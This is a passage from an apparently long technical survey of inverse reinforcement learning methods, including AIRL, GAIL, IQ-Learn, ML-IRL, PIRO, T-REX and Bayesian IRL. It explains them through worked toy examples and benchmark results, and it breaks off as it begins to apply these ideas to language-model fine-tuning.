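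Guided cost learning has a similar structure, with the policy as the generator. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that with the right discriminator the two are mathematically equivalent. If real trajectories have probability p and the generator's have probability q, the best possible discriminator is

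D(ζ) = p(ζ) / (p(ζ) + q(ζ))

Normally a network has to learn D as a whole, because nobody can compute q for an image generator. For a policy, however, q is easy to compute from the probabilities of the actions. The network then only has to learn the unknown part, p, which we can write as exp(f):

D(ζ) = exp(f(ζ)) / (exp(f(ζ)) + q(ζ))

Suppose the real data are Ben's trips, with 70% on the fastest route, 20% on the middle one and 10% on the slowest, and an untrained policy picks each route a third of the time. Given equal numbers of trips from Ben and from the policy, the best discriminator outputs 0.68, 0.38 and 0.23 for the three routes, in that order. These outputs require f to be log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1. Relative to the slowest route, that gives rewards of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the same values that the maximum-entropy method found. Training the discriminator therefore recovers the reward,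 up to a constant, without computing Z.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When f is written as the reward minus log Z, the value of Z that suits the discriminator best is the importance-sampling estimate, and the discriminator's gradient equals the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL. The policy's side takes one line of algebra. If the policy's training signal is log D − log(1 − D), then

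log D(ζ) − log(1 − D(ζ)) = f(ζ) − log q(ζ)

The average of −log q is the policy's entropy, so the policy maximises reward plus entropy, just as the sampler in guided cost learning does.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues argue that a discriminator is useful even when q is available, because the simpler alternative, behavioural cloning, works badly when the policy is too limited to represent everything the demonstrators do. Behavioural cloning adjusts the policy until the demonstrations are likely under it. Suppose half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the policy can represent only one broad band of paths. Cloning widens the band to cover both groups, which puts a lot of probability on hitting the tree. Adversarial training tends to settle on one side instead, so the policy's behaviour is less varied than the drivers' but looks like something a driver would do.

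### Imitation without a usable reward

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), also from 2016, uses the same contest with an ordinary discriminator, which takes in a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce states and actions that look like the demonstrator's. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon were interested only in the policy. They proposed to bypass the IRL step and did not analyse the reward.

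GAIL's discriminator does not end up as a usable reward function, even though the policy trains on its output. As the policy improves, its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the demonstrator's. Once the two match, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. A new policy trained from scratch on that output would receive the same reward for driving well as for driving into a tree.

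In Ben's example, a discriminator built from f and q would also end at 0.5 for all three routes, but f would still be log 0.7, log 0.2 and log 0.1. The formula accounts for the policy separately, so f has to keep representing Ben's habits even when the policy matches them.

### Judging one step at a time

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were to their knowledge the first to run the method that Finn, Christiano and colleagues had described. It failed on all but the simplest of four benchmark tasks. A discriminator that judges whole trajectories easily overfits to the examples it has seen, and then gives the policy little guidance. Their own algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), judges single steps:

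D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

This trains well, but the f it learns contains nothing that behavioural cloning would not have found. Once the policy matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so exp(f(s, a)) must equal π(a | s), and f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. By the soft Bellman equations, this equals Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action. The advantage is a valid answer to the IRL problem, because the demonstrator's policy is optimal when the advantage is used as the reward.

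Ana, for example, washes up on 73% of evenings whether she finds the kitchen clean or dirty, so f is log 0.73 = −0.31 for washing up and log 0.27 = −1.31 for leaving the dishes. If her flatmate were replaced by the one who washes up nine evenings out of ten, the soft equations predict that, under her true costs, Ana would wash up on only 35% of evenings. But f penalises leaving the dishes and not a dirty kitchen, so a policy trained on it with the new flatmate would still wash up on 73% of evenings.

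Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. The advantage differs from the true reward by potential shaping, which leaves optimal behaviour unchanged under the old dynamics. Because f depends only on the state and the action, it has the old consequences of each action built in, so it still rewards washing up for producing a clean kitchen even though a clean kitchen no longer depends on it.

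They instead want a disentangled reward. A learned reward is disentangled, for a given true reward and set of dynamics, if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

AIRL tries to obtain a disentangled reward by splitting f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state. The function g is the reward that AIRL keeps, and it depends only on the current state. The function h is meant to absorb the shaping and is not used to train policies for new environments.

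To see why this might work, suppose that the true reward R also depends only on the state, and that each action has only one possible outcome. The advantage is then R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as f. The discriminator therefore fits perfectly when g equals R and h equals V. Fu and colleagues prove that under one further condition this is the only perfect fit, apart from constants, so AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant that does not affect behaviour.

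The assumption that rewards depend only on the state is strong. Ana dislikes washing up, which is an action. If the reward can depend only on whether the kitchen is clean, the only one that reproduces her 73% has a penalty of 2.5 for a dirty kitchen. This reward fits the old flat perfectly, but with the new flatmate it predicts that she washes up on 55% of evenings instead of 35%, which gets her preference the wrong way round. Letting g depend on actions doesn't solve this in general, because it makes the entangled reward possible again. Fu and colleagues prove that when the true reward depends only on the state, any learned reward that is disentangled under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

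The further condition, decomposability, requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

This condition fails for a piece that must move one square up, down or sideways on a chessboard each turn. The piece changes colour with every move, so no black square is linked to a white one. Adding the discount factor γ to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from the reward of every white one changes the discounted total of every route from a given square by the same amount. The best moves therefore stay the same, and no demonstration could reveal the change. But if a new rule let the piece stand still, a policy trained on the altered reward would have a reason to stop on a black square that the true reward never gave it. If the piece had been free to stand still during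 the demonstrations, every square would have been linked and this problem would not have arisen.

### A moved wall and a damaged ant

Fu and colleagues first checked the theory in small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, where only one state carried a reward. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward. AIRL with a reward on states and actions recovered the advantage instead, and a policy trained on it did only slightly better than random choice after the dynamics changed.

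The next experiments used simulated physics. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. In the demonstrations it goes round a wall on the left, but in the test environment the way round is on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently produced a policy that reached the goal. GAIL's trained policy, transferred directly, scored −29.9, and the two versions of the whole-trajectory method scored −40.2 and −41.8 (higher is better). These methods had effectively learned to take the left-hand path, which was now blocked.

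In another test, a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, learned to run forwards. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs, so it needed a new way of moving. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward made the ant turn to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, scoring 130.3. GAIL's policy had been nearly optimal in the undamaged body but failed to move the damaged ant forwards, scoring −58.8. The whole-trajectory method scored −44.8 and −43.4.

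AIRL's reward therefore carried over to a body that the demonstrator never had, but a policy trained on the true reward in the damaged ant scored 315.5, well over twice as much. Both policies were trained with the same optimiser, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), so the gap comes from the learned reward, which was either wrong or harder to optimise. Fu and colleagues describe why it might be harder to optimise. A reward trained alongside a policy tends to fit behaviour near the current policy and lose the signal that guided earlier ones, so it may be a poor guide for a policy trained from scratch. They reduced this effect by training the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

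The restriction to states also has a price when nothing changes between training and testing. Fu and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary imitation, giving each one 50 demonstrations:

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-trajectory method | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
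| AIRL, states only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

With rewards on states and actions, AIRL imitates about as well as GAIL, which counts against the view that IRL is wasteful for anyone who only wants a policy. Only the version with state-only rewards learns a reward that transfers, but it scores less than half as much as the state-action version when imitating on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

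These results are limited evidence about deep rewards, because in the maze and ant experiments g was a linear function and only the discarded shaping term h was a neural network. A linear reward may be enough for running forwards. The tests did not address the harder question of whether AIRL could separate a complicated reward from its shaping. The demonstrators were also policies that the researchers had trained on the true reward, so they made none of the systematic mistakes that people make.

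In *oIRL*, Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020) used AIRL as a baseline for a method that breaks a task into subtasks. On an ant with legs twice as long, AIRL scored −11.6, against 142.9 for training on the true reward. On an ant with one shortened leg, it scored 134.3, against 335.4. Venuto and colleagues put the trained policy into the new body without retraining it on the learned reward. The low scores are therefore evidence that AIRL's policies transfer badly, as GAIL's did, but they do not show how well its rewards transfer, so they are not a failed replication.

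### Conditions for recovering the reward

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows a flaw in the decomposability condition using a world of three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to the left end, stays in the middle or moves to the right end, with a probability of one third each. Once at an end, it never leaves. The condition holds because the middle can lead to all three states, which links them. But if those probabilities are the same whatever the agent does, watching its actions can't reveal which end it prefers. For its behaviour to reveal a preference between two states, the agent must have some control over which one it reaches.

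Zhang and colleagues propose a different condition:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P is the table of probabilities of moving between states under the demonstrator's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition requires that the demonstrator can end up for good in only one state or one group of states. The three-state world fails the condition because it has two.

The new condition doesn't guarantee a transferable reward either. The chessboard satisfies it if the player makes each legal move some of the time, because the piece can then get from any square to any other. Yet adding γ to the reward on black squares and subtracting 1 from the reward on white squares still leaves behaviour unchanged. The proof fails because it solves an equation relating the unknown shaping to the unknown error in the reward by setting the error to zero, which assumes what it was supposed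 to prove.

*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) has the same difficulty. It argues that large environments almost always meet the rank condition. It treats the unknown P as random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely, and shows that the condition then holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this result. But in such a random world any state can lead directly to any other, so there is no way to get stuck and the condition holds automatically. In a maze, one step leads only to neighbouring positions. The paper's extension to worlds with barriers covers only a limited number of blocked moves. The paper concludes that AIRL's failures must come from the training algorithm and not from the framework, but the mathematics does not support a conclusion that strong.

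### The choice of optimiser

The experiments in the two 2024 papers are more useful than the theorems. AIRL can use any reinforcement learning algorithm to improve its policy, and several researchers who replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC) had reported that the resulting rewards transferred poorly. SAC learns from old recordings as well as new ones, so it needs fewer trials, and it adds an entropy bonus to the reward.

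Zhang and colleagues compared SAC with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from what the current policy has just done. They tested five transfers:

- from the maze with its opening on the right to one with its opening on the left
- from the same right-hand maze to a more complicated maze
- from a maze with two barriers to that complicated maze
- from the ordinary ant to the ant with disabled legs
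- from the ordinary ant to one with legs twice as long

The best combination, PPO-AIRL + SAC, used PPO while learning the reward and SAC while training a new policy on it. In all five transfers, it performed nearly as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. To check that the results didn't depend on when reward learning stopped, Zhang and colleagues also tested rewards from five random points late in training, and these worked about as well as the final one.

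Despite its failure, SAC made AIRL better at imitation. On four standard tasks without transfer, AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and came close to the demonstrator's score. Judging the two versions by imitation alone would therefore have favoured the one with the worse reward.

The results also make failed transfers harder to interpret. With PPO used for both learning the reward and training the new policy, the method did well in the simplest maze transfer but fell behind in the other four. Training the new policy with SAC instead fixed this, although the reward was still learned in the same way. So a low score in a new environment may mean that the reward is bad, or only that the optimiser did not find good behaviour for it. Comparing the result with a policy trained on the true reward by the same optimiser helps to separate these cases, but researchers can do this only where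 they already know the true reward.

It is less clear why SAC spoils the reward. Zhang and colleagues blame the entropy bonus. They derive an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. The term arises because they assume that the demonstrator only maximises reward, while the learner also receives a bonus for randomness. It would cancel if the demonstrator followed the maximum-entropy model, as AIRL assumes. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead blame the reuse of old recordings, which they say makes training more erratic. SAC differs from PPO in both respects, so comparing the two can't show which explanation is right. An algorithm that reuses recordings without an entropy bonus could help to separate them. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its training signal faded before it learned to imitate the demonstrator.

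Zhang, Zhou and Zhou report the same five transfers with the same outcome. Two of the three also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent replication.

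## Methods based on Q-functions, rankings and Bayesian inference

Adversarial training can also fail for reasons other than the optimiser. Kang notes that AIRL shares the usual problems of GANs. The alternating updates may never converge, or may converge on a poor solution, and the policy may reproduce only a narrow part of what the demonstrator does. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, left AIRL out of their main results table because it performed poorly even after a lot of tuning. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, cite tests from 2018 in which the leading IRL methods failed on Atari video games even with near-optimal demonstrations.

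Part of the difficulty is that the reward and the policy are each updated in response to the other. The reward rises wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the current policy, the policy moves there, and the next update may lower the reward again. If both updates are large, the reward and policy can cycle around the solution without getting closer to it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by learning a single function, slowing the reward updates, or fitting the reward without a policy in the training loop.

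### One function instead of two

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the fact that in the soft Bellman equations a Q-function already determines both the policy and the soft value V. Rearranging the same equations shows that it determines the reward too:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

This is the inverse Bellman equation. In Ana's kitchen, the soft value of a clean kitchen is −3.43, and Q there is −3.75 for washing up and −4.75 for leaving the dishes. Washing up leads to another clean kitchen, so its reward is −3.75 + 0.8 × 3.43, or −1, which matches her true reward. If she leaves the dishes, the average value of the next state is −5.93, so the reward is −4.75 + 0.8 × 5.93, or 0.

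IQ-Learn therefore trains one network, for Q, and calculates the reward from it afterwards. Training maximises

(average r on the demonstrations) − (1 − γ) × (V of the starting state) − (penalty on large r)

where r is the reward that the current Q implies. Garg and colleagues prove that this objective has a single peak when Q can be any function. The expected next value can come from the next states in the recordings, so the method can also learn without any trials of its own.

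When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, the sum over actions that defines V is infeasible to compute. A separate policy network approximates V, and training alternates between updating the policy and updating the Q-function. The policy's updates lower the same quantity that the Q-function's updates raise. This partly restores the adversarial game of earlier methods, in the tasks where that game was most unstable.

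In Garg and colleagues' own tests, the method scored 5,227.1 on a simulated humanoid after a single demonstration, compared with 5,312.8 for the demonstrator and 232.6 for GAIL. With 20 demonstrations per Atari game, it matched the demonstrator on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the rewards it recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards.

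### What the recovered reward inherits

The correlation of 0.99 describes one task under the dynamics on which the method trained, and Kang shows why it may not carry over. With unlimited data, the first two terms of the objective add up to the average log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, which behavioural cloning also maximises. Adding the same number to all the Q-values in one state leaves this sum unchanged but changes the implied reward. The choice between the resulting rewards therefore depends only on the penalty, which contains no information about which reward is true.

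Apart from an added constant, the rewards that make Ana wash up on 73% of evenings are those for which 0.4 × D − c = 1, where D is her penalty for a dirty kitchen and c her penalty for washing up. If the penalty on large rewards is light enough not to change the fitted policy, it selects the one with the smallest average square over her evenings, which has D = 0.62 and c = −0.75. This reward implies that Ana hardly minds a dirty kitchen and enjoys washing up. With the new flatmate, a policy trained on it would wash up on 69% of evenings, instead of the 35% that her true penalties imply.

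The old dynamics affect this choice directly, because the penalty weights each situation by how often Ana met it with her old flatmate. They also have an effect through errors in the network. An exact Q-function would cancel against the expected next value, but a trained network only approximates it, and Zeng and colleagues point out that the remainder still depends on the old dynamics. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this dependence as a limitation that prevents "trivial use" of the reward in new settings.

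Zeng and colleagues tested IQ-Learn's reward on the damaged ant that Fu and colleagues had used for AIRL. A policy trained on that reward scored −1.04, while one trained on the true reward scored 320.15.

### Slowing the reward down

Zeng and colleagues kept a separate reward network and sought a stable way to train it. Their method, maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL), looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrations most likely, and it has the same gradient as maximum-entropy IRL. They prove that the two methods solve equivalent problems when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

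Each round improves the policy once under the current reward, records one trajectory from it, and makes one small update to the reward. Guided cost learning had already alternated between policy and reward updates in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues add an analysis of how small the reward updates must be. The policy converges quickly when the reward is fixed, so if the reward changes slowly enough, the policy stays close to the best one for the current reward, and the gradient estimated from its behaviour stays close to the true gradient.

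With reward steps proportional to 1/√K over K rounds, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. When the gradient is near zero, no small change to the parameters would make the demonstrations noticeably more likely. With a neural network, this may be only a local optimum. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the theory to global optima, provided the network is wide enough.

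Zeng and colleagues' proof also assumes that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows, which isn't true of a robot that breaks when it falls over.

On the damaged ant, ML-IRL with a state-only reward scored 187.69, far above IQ-Learn but only 59% of the score achieved with the true reward. The AIRL score in the comparison, 130.3, is the figure Fu and colleagues published in 2017, so it probably doesn't come from a new run. AIRL can score higher with better optimisers.

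In a variant of the test, ML-IRL learned its reward in the damaged body from recordings of the healthy ant, and scored 221.51. Using the demonstrations to learn a reward in the new environment therefore worked better than transferring a reward already learned, at least where the new environment was available for training.

Restricting ML-IRL to state-only rewards does little harm to its performance in ordinary imitation. On the half-cheetah, where the same restriction had greatly reduced AIRL's score, ML-IRL scored 4,472.9 with state-only rewards and 4,086.9 with rewards on states and actions.

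### A guarantee of steady progress

ML-IRL's guarantee applies to the average over many rounds, so any single update may still make the fit worse. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) wanted each reward update to leave the demonstrations at least as likely as before.

It is expensive to check this directly, because every candidate reward has its own optimal policy. Trust Region Reward Optimization (TRRO) therefore holds the old policy fixed and scores a candidate by how much more reward it gives to the demonstrations than to that policy's behaviour. For tiny changes this score, the surrogate, moves exactly as the likelihood does. For larger ones, Chen and colleagues prove that

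new likelihood ≥ surrogate − C × (largest change in the reward of any state and action)

TRRO chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side. If the reward stays the same, the right-hand side equals the current likelihood, so its maximum is at least that high, and the likelihood never falls. The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the exact optimal policy after each update.

C is so large that the guarantee is useless in practice. It is at least 2|A| / (1 − γ)², where |A| is the number of actions, so it is at least 100 in Ana's kitchen. Suppose the largest change in any reward is ε. The demonstrator's discounted visits add up to 5, and so do the old policy's, so the surrogate can rise by at most 10ε. The penalty is C × ε, which is at least 100ε and always outweighs the gain. The penalty also outweighs the gain for any other discount factor above zero and any number of actions. A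 procedure that followed the theory exactly would therefore keep its first reward for ever, and the likelihood would never fall only because it would never change.

Chen and colleagues say that C is often too large, which makes the updates too small. Their practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable weight. The weight increases if the last update changed the rewards of sampled states and actions by more than a target amount, and decreases if the change was much smaller than the target. PIRO also uses several rounds of soft actor-critic instead of an exact optimal policy. It has no theoretical guarantee, so the support for it is empirical.

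Those results are good. The table gives scores for some of the nine tasks, averaged over five runs. Each method learned from one demonstration, or from ten on the pen task, in which a robot hand turns a pen.

| Task | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 991.4 | 3,589.8 | 5,382.5 | 5,967.2 | 5,926.2 |
| Humanoid | 281.4 | 1,847.5 | 5,573.4 | 5,954.9 | 5,501.0 |
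| Hopper | 13.5 | 3,424.5 | 3,316.4 | 3,362.0 | 3,632.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,251.4 | 3,825.5 | 11,873.2 | 12,587.4 | 12,266.1 |
| Ant in a large maze | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| Pen | −593.9 | −751.9 | −251.2 | 254.0 | 1,062.5 |

PIRO scored highest of the methods tested on every task except Hopper, where GAIL scored higher. Its margin over ML-IRL was modest on the standard running tasks and large in the mazes. A round of training took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as ML-IRL, while AIRL took 5 to 8 seconds.

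The rival methods' scores are less trustworthy. IQ-Learn reached 98% of the demonstrator's score on the humanoid in Garg and colleagues' tests, but 34% here. The gap is even larger for f-IRL, which fits a state-only reward by matching the states the demonstrator visits. It scored 5,243.9 on the humanoid for Zeng and colleagues and 470.4 for Chen and colleagues, who used the same source of demonstrations but standardised the batch sizes and the number of training steps. Either these methods are very sensitive to such settings, which would support the complaint about instability, or some of the reruns went wrong. Either way, a ranking of methods based on one laboratory's table is weak evidence.

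Chen and colleagues tested reward transfer only once, on a simulated moon lander. They learned a reward in still air, used it to train a new policy in wind, and showed that the policy usually landed. They did not compare this result with other methods or with the true reward.

### Classification, then regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) drops joint training. Its method, GenPQR, first fits an ordinary classifier that predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. The logarithm of the predicted probabilities is already a reward that explains the behaviour, as the analysis of AIRL showed, but it depends on the dynamics of the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. To choose a different reward, GenPQR needs outside information about it. In the simplest case, this is the reward g(s) of one reference action in every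 state.

The method then estimates a Q-function by repeated regression on the recorded transitions:

Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ × (expected Q of the reference action in the next state)

The reward of any action is its Q-value minus the reference action's Q-value, plus g(s). Neither step involves a game, and both can be done with standard software.

If leaving the dishes is Ana's reference action, and we know that it is worth 0 in a clean kitchen and −5 in a dirty one, the equations correctly give −1 for washing up in a clean kitchen. If we instead treat leaving the dishes as "doing nothing" and set its reward to 0 everywhere, as economists often do with such actions, the equations imply that Ana doesn't mind a dirty kitchen and gains 1 from washing up. Both sets of rewards fit her behaviour perfectly. The method can also work with a known average reward over several actions, but some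 information about the reward must always come from outside the recordings.

Such facts can come from a separate dataset. In one simulation with 20 actions, the researchers added 5,000 trajectories that recorded states and noisy measurements of the reward, but no actions. The mean squared error of the recovered rewards fell from 0.443 with a reference action alone to 0.210 with the added data. An earlier method, DeepPQR, had an error of 2.253 because part of its estimation uses only the occasions when the demonstrator took the reference action. All these tests used a simulated demonstrator who fitted the behavioural model.

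GenPQR can estimate rewards inaccurately when a demonstrator is nearly deterministic, because it relies on the logarithms of estimated action probabilities. If Ana leaves the dishes once in a thousand evenings, a small error in estimating that probability causes a large error in its logarithm, which carries over to the estimated reward.

The same paper proves that recovering the reward is often unnecessary. If the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, the log-probabilities from the classifier rank any two policies in the same order as the true reward, with the same margin between them. A more faithful reward is worth recovering only for predicting behaviour under changed conditions or for interpreting the reward itself.

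### Learning from ranked demonstrations

These methods all infer a reward that justifies what the demonstrator did, so a policy trained on that reward will do about as well as the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues developed Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) to do better. It takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor, and fits a reward that explains the ranking.

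A neural network assigns a reward to each state, and R(ζ) is the sum of these rewards along trajectory ζ. The method models the probability that trajectory B ranks above trajectory A as

P(B above A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the ranked pairs, which is an ordinary classification problem. It does not require the dynamics, the demonstrator's actions or a policy. Reinforcement learning begins only after the reward has been learned.

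Suppose Ben has just moved to the city and knows only three routes, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes. He always ranks shorter routes higher. A reward of −0.106 per minute gives a 74% probability that he ranks the 20-minute route above the 30-minute one, and larger penalties fit better because his ranking is consistent. Any of these rewards also ranks a 10-minute route above every route he has driven, whereas a method that imitated his driving would never search for one.

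The extrapolation depends on the network having learned the right pattern, though. If Ben's quicker routes also use more of the ring road, a reward for driving on the ring road explains the ranking just as well, and a policy trained on it might keep circling the city. Nothing would correct the reward, because reward learning ends before the policy finds such behaviour. Adversarial methods are better in this respect because they keep comparing the policy's latest behaviour with the demonstrations.

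Brown and colleagues used three simulated robots to test whether T-REX extrapolates well. They saved a policy at regular intervals while it trained on the true reward, recorded one run from each saved version, and kept only runs from the early, worse part of training. For the half-cheetah, the smallest set contained the 9 worst runs. They cut 50-step pieces from the 1,000-step runs and formed 5,000 random pairs, labelling each piece with the rank of its run. Some labels were wrong, because a good run can include a bad piece, but the large number of pairs made up for these errors. They trained five networks separately, averaged their reward outputs, and added a standard penalty for using too much force.

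Across these robots and a set of Atari games, T-REX outperformed the leading imitation methods, and its policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The Atari results are notable because earlier IRL methods had failed there and the networks had no hand-designed features. T-REX also tolerated considerable noise in the rankings, and it could even work without explicit rankings by treating an improving learner's later attempts as better than its earlier ones.

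In the robot experiments, however, the rankings came from the true reward. These experiments show that an accurate ranking of poor behaviour can be enough to learn from, but not that people can rank behaviour accurately in tasks they perform badly.

A ranking can provide information about the reward that observed behaviour cannot. A single strict ranking rules out the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour. Ana's perfect record of washing up showed only that D is at least 2.5 times c. She could also be asked to compare two imaginary fortnights. In one, she never washes up and comes home to a dirty kitchen once. In the other, she washes up twelve times and the kitchen is always clean. If she prefers the first, D is less than 12 times c. That is enough to conclude that she should leave the dishes to her new flatmate, which no amount of watching her with the old one could have shown.

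### A distribution over rewards

A T-REX reward is a single best guess, with no indication of where it is unreliable. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL replaces the single guess with a probability for every candidate reward:

P(reward | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer believed beforehand. The factor before it is the likelihood, which Ramachandran and Amir calculated with the Boltzmann formula. The result is the posterior.

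Suppose there are three candidates for Ana's costs: A has D = 5 and c = 1, B has D = 2.5 and c = 0, and C has D = 5 and c = 3. The prior is 50% for A and 25% each for B and C. With β = 1, Ana would wash up on 73% of evenings under either A or B, and on 27% under C. If she washes up on seven evenings out of ten, that record is about 55 times as likely under either A or B as under C. The posterior is then 66% for A, 33% for B and less than 1% for C.

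The posterior is easy to calculate for three candidate rewards, but real problems have far too many candidates. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior by proposing small random changes to the reward and accepting or rejecting each one according to its probability. Every proposal required more planning to compute new Q-values, which is impractical for a neural network trained on images.

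Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids the planning by using T-REX's ranking formula as the likelihood. It trains a network to turn images into a short list of features, freezes the network, and samples only the weights that combine these features into a reward. It computes each demonstration's feature totals once, so evaluating a proposed set of weights takes a few multiplications. However, the posterior covers uncertainty about the weights but not about the features, so if the features leave out something that matters, every sampled reward will leave it out too.

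AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) keeps the Boltzmann likelihood but avoids sampling. One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and another represents Q. Joint training, which needs only recorded demonstrations, makes the demonstrated actions likely, keeps the rewards near the prior, and keeps the two networks roughly consistent with the Bellman equation. AVRIL imitated demonstrators less well than IQ-Learn in Garg and colleagues' three offline tests, but those tests didn't measure the quality of AVRIL's uncertainty estimates.

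Those estimates justify the extra trouble because they allow cautious choices. Suppose Ana could buy a dishwasher that would end her washing up but leave her with a dirty kitchen one evening in ten. Compared with washing up every evening, she would gain 0.5 per evening under candidate A and lose 0.25 under B. On average the machine looks worth having. A cautious assistant might instead judge each option by its results under the less favourable rewards that still have substantial probability, and advise against the machine or ask Ana first. Bayesian REX supports this on a larger scale by scoring a policy under thousands of sampled rewards. Someone can then reject a policy that looks excellent on average but does very badly under some of those rewards.

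More data will not help the assistant decide between A and B, because both give Ana's behaviour exactly the same probability. Each new evening multiplies their posterior probabilities by the same number, so A, which began twice as probable as B, will still be twice as probable after a thousand evenings. The advice about the dishwasher therefore depends on the observer's prior, although it may look like a conclusion from data. The posterior still gives B some probability, whereas a single best guess would have left it out. But it can do this only for rewards that the prior included, and a prior that strongly favoured A would make the assistant confident for no good reason.

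The table below compares the main methods so far. "Trials" means the learner must act in the environment, or a simulator of it, while it learns.

| Method | Needs besides demonstrations | Returns | Reward meant to transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing | Policy | Has none |
| Feature matching (Abbeel and Ng) | Features and dynamics | Mixture of policies | No |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, linear or deep | Dynamics | Reward and policy | Yes |
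| Guided cost learning | Trials | Reward and policy | Only for simpler tasks |
| GAIL | Trials | Policy | No |
| AIRL | Trials | Reward and policy | Yes, if state-only |
| IQ-Learn | Recorded next states | Q-function, which gives both | No |
| ML-IRL and PIRO | Trials | Reward and policy | Yes, preferably state-only |
| GenPQR | Recorded next states and a known reward for some action | Reward and policy | Yes, if the known reward is right |
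| T-REX | Rankings | Reward | To better behaviour in the same environment |
| Bayesian IRL | Dynamics and a prior | Distribution over rewards | Yes, with its uncertainty |
| Bayesian REX | Rankings and a prior | Distribution over rewards | As for T-REX, with its uncertainty |
| AVRIL | Recorded next states and a prior | Distribution over rewards, and a policy | Not its main aim |

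## Inferring rewards from demonstrations for language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. The demonstrations are responses that people or stronger models have written. The dynamics are known and deterministic, because each action appends the chosen token to the text.

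The dynamics therefore never change, and nobody has to estimate them. A reward for text doesn't have to keep working after a wall moves or a leg is damaged, though it does have to hold for new prompts. The difficulty is the number of states. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the vocabulary of Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, which allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token replies.

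### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward it implies

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on demonstrations by raising the probability it gives to each token the demonstrator wrote, given the prompt and the demonstrator's earlier tokens. This is behavioural cloning, and it has the usual weakness that the model trains only on continuing the demonstrator's text but in use has to continue its own. An ordinary model can't delete a bad token, so it has to carry on from its mistakes.

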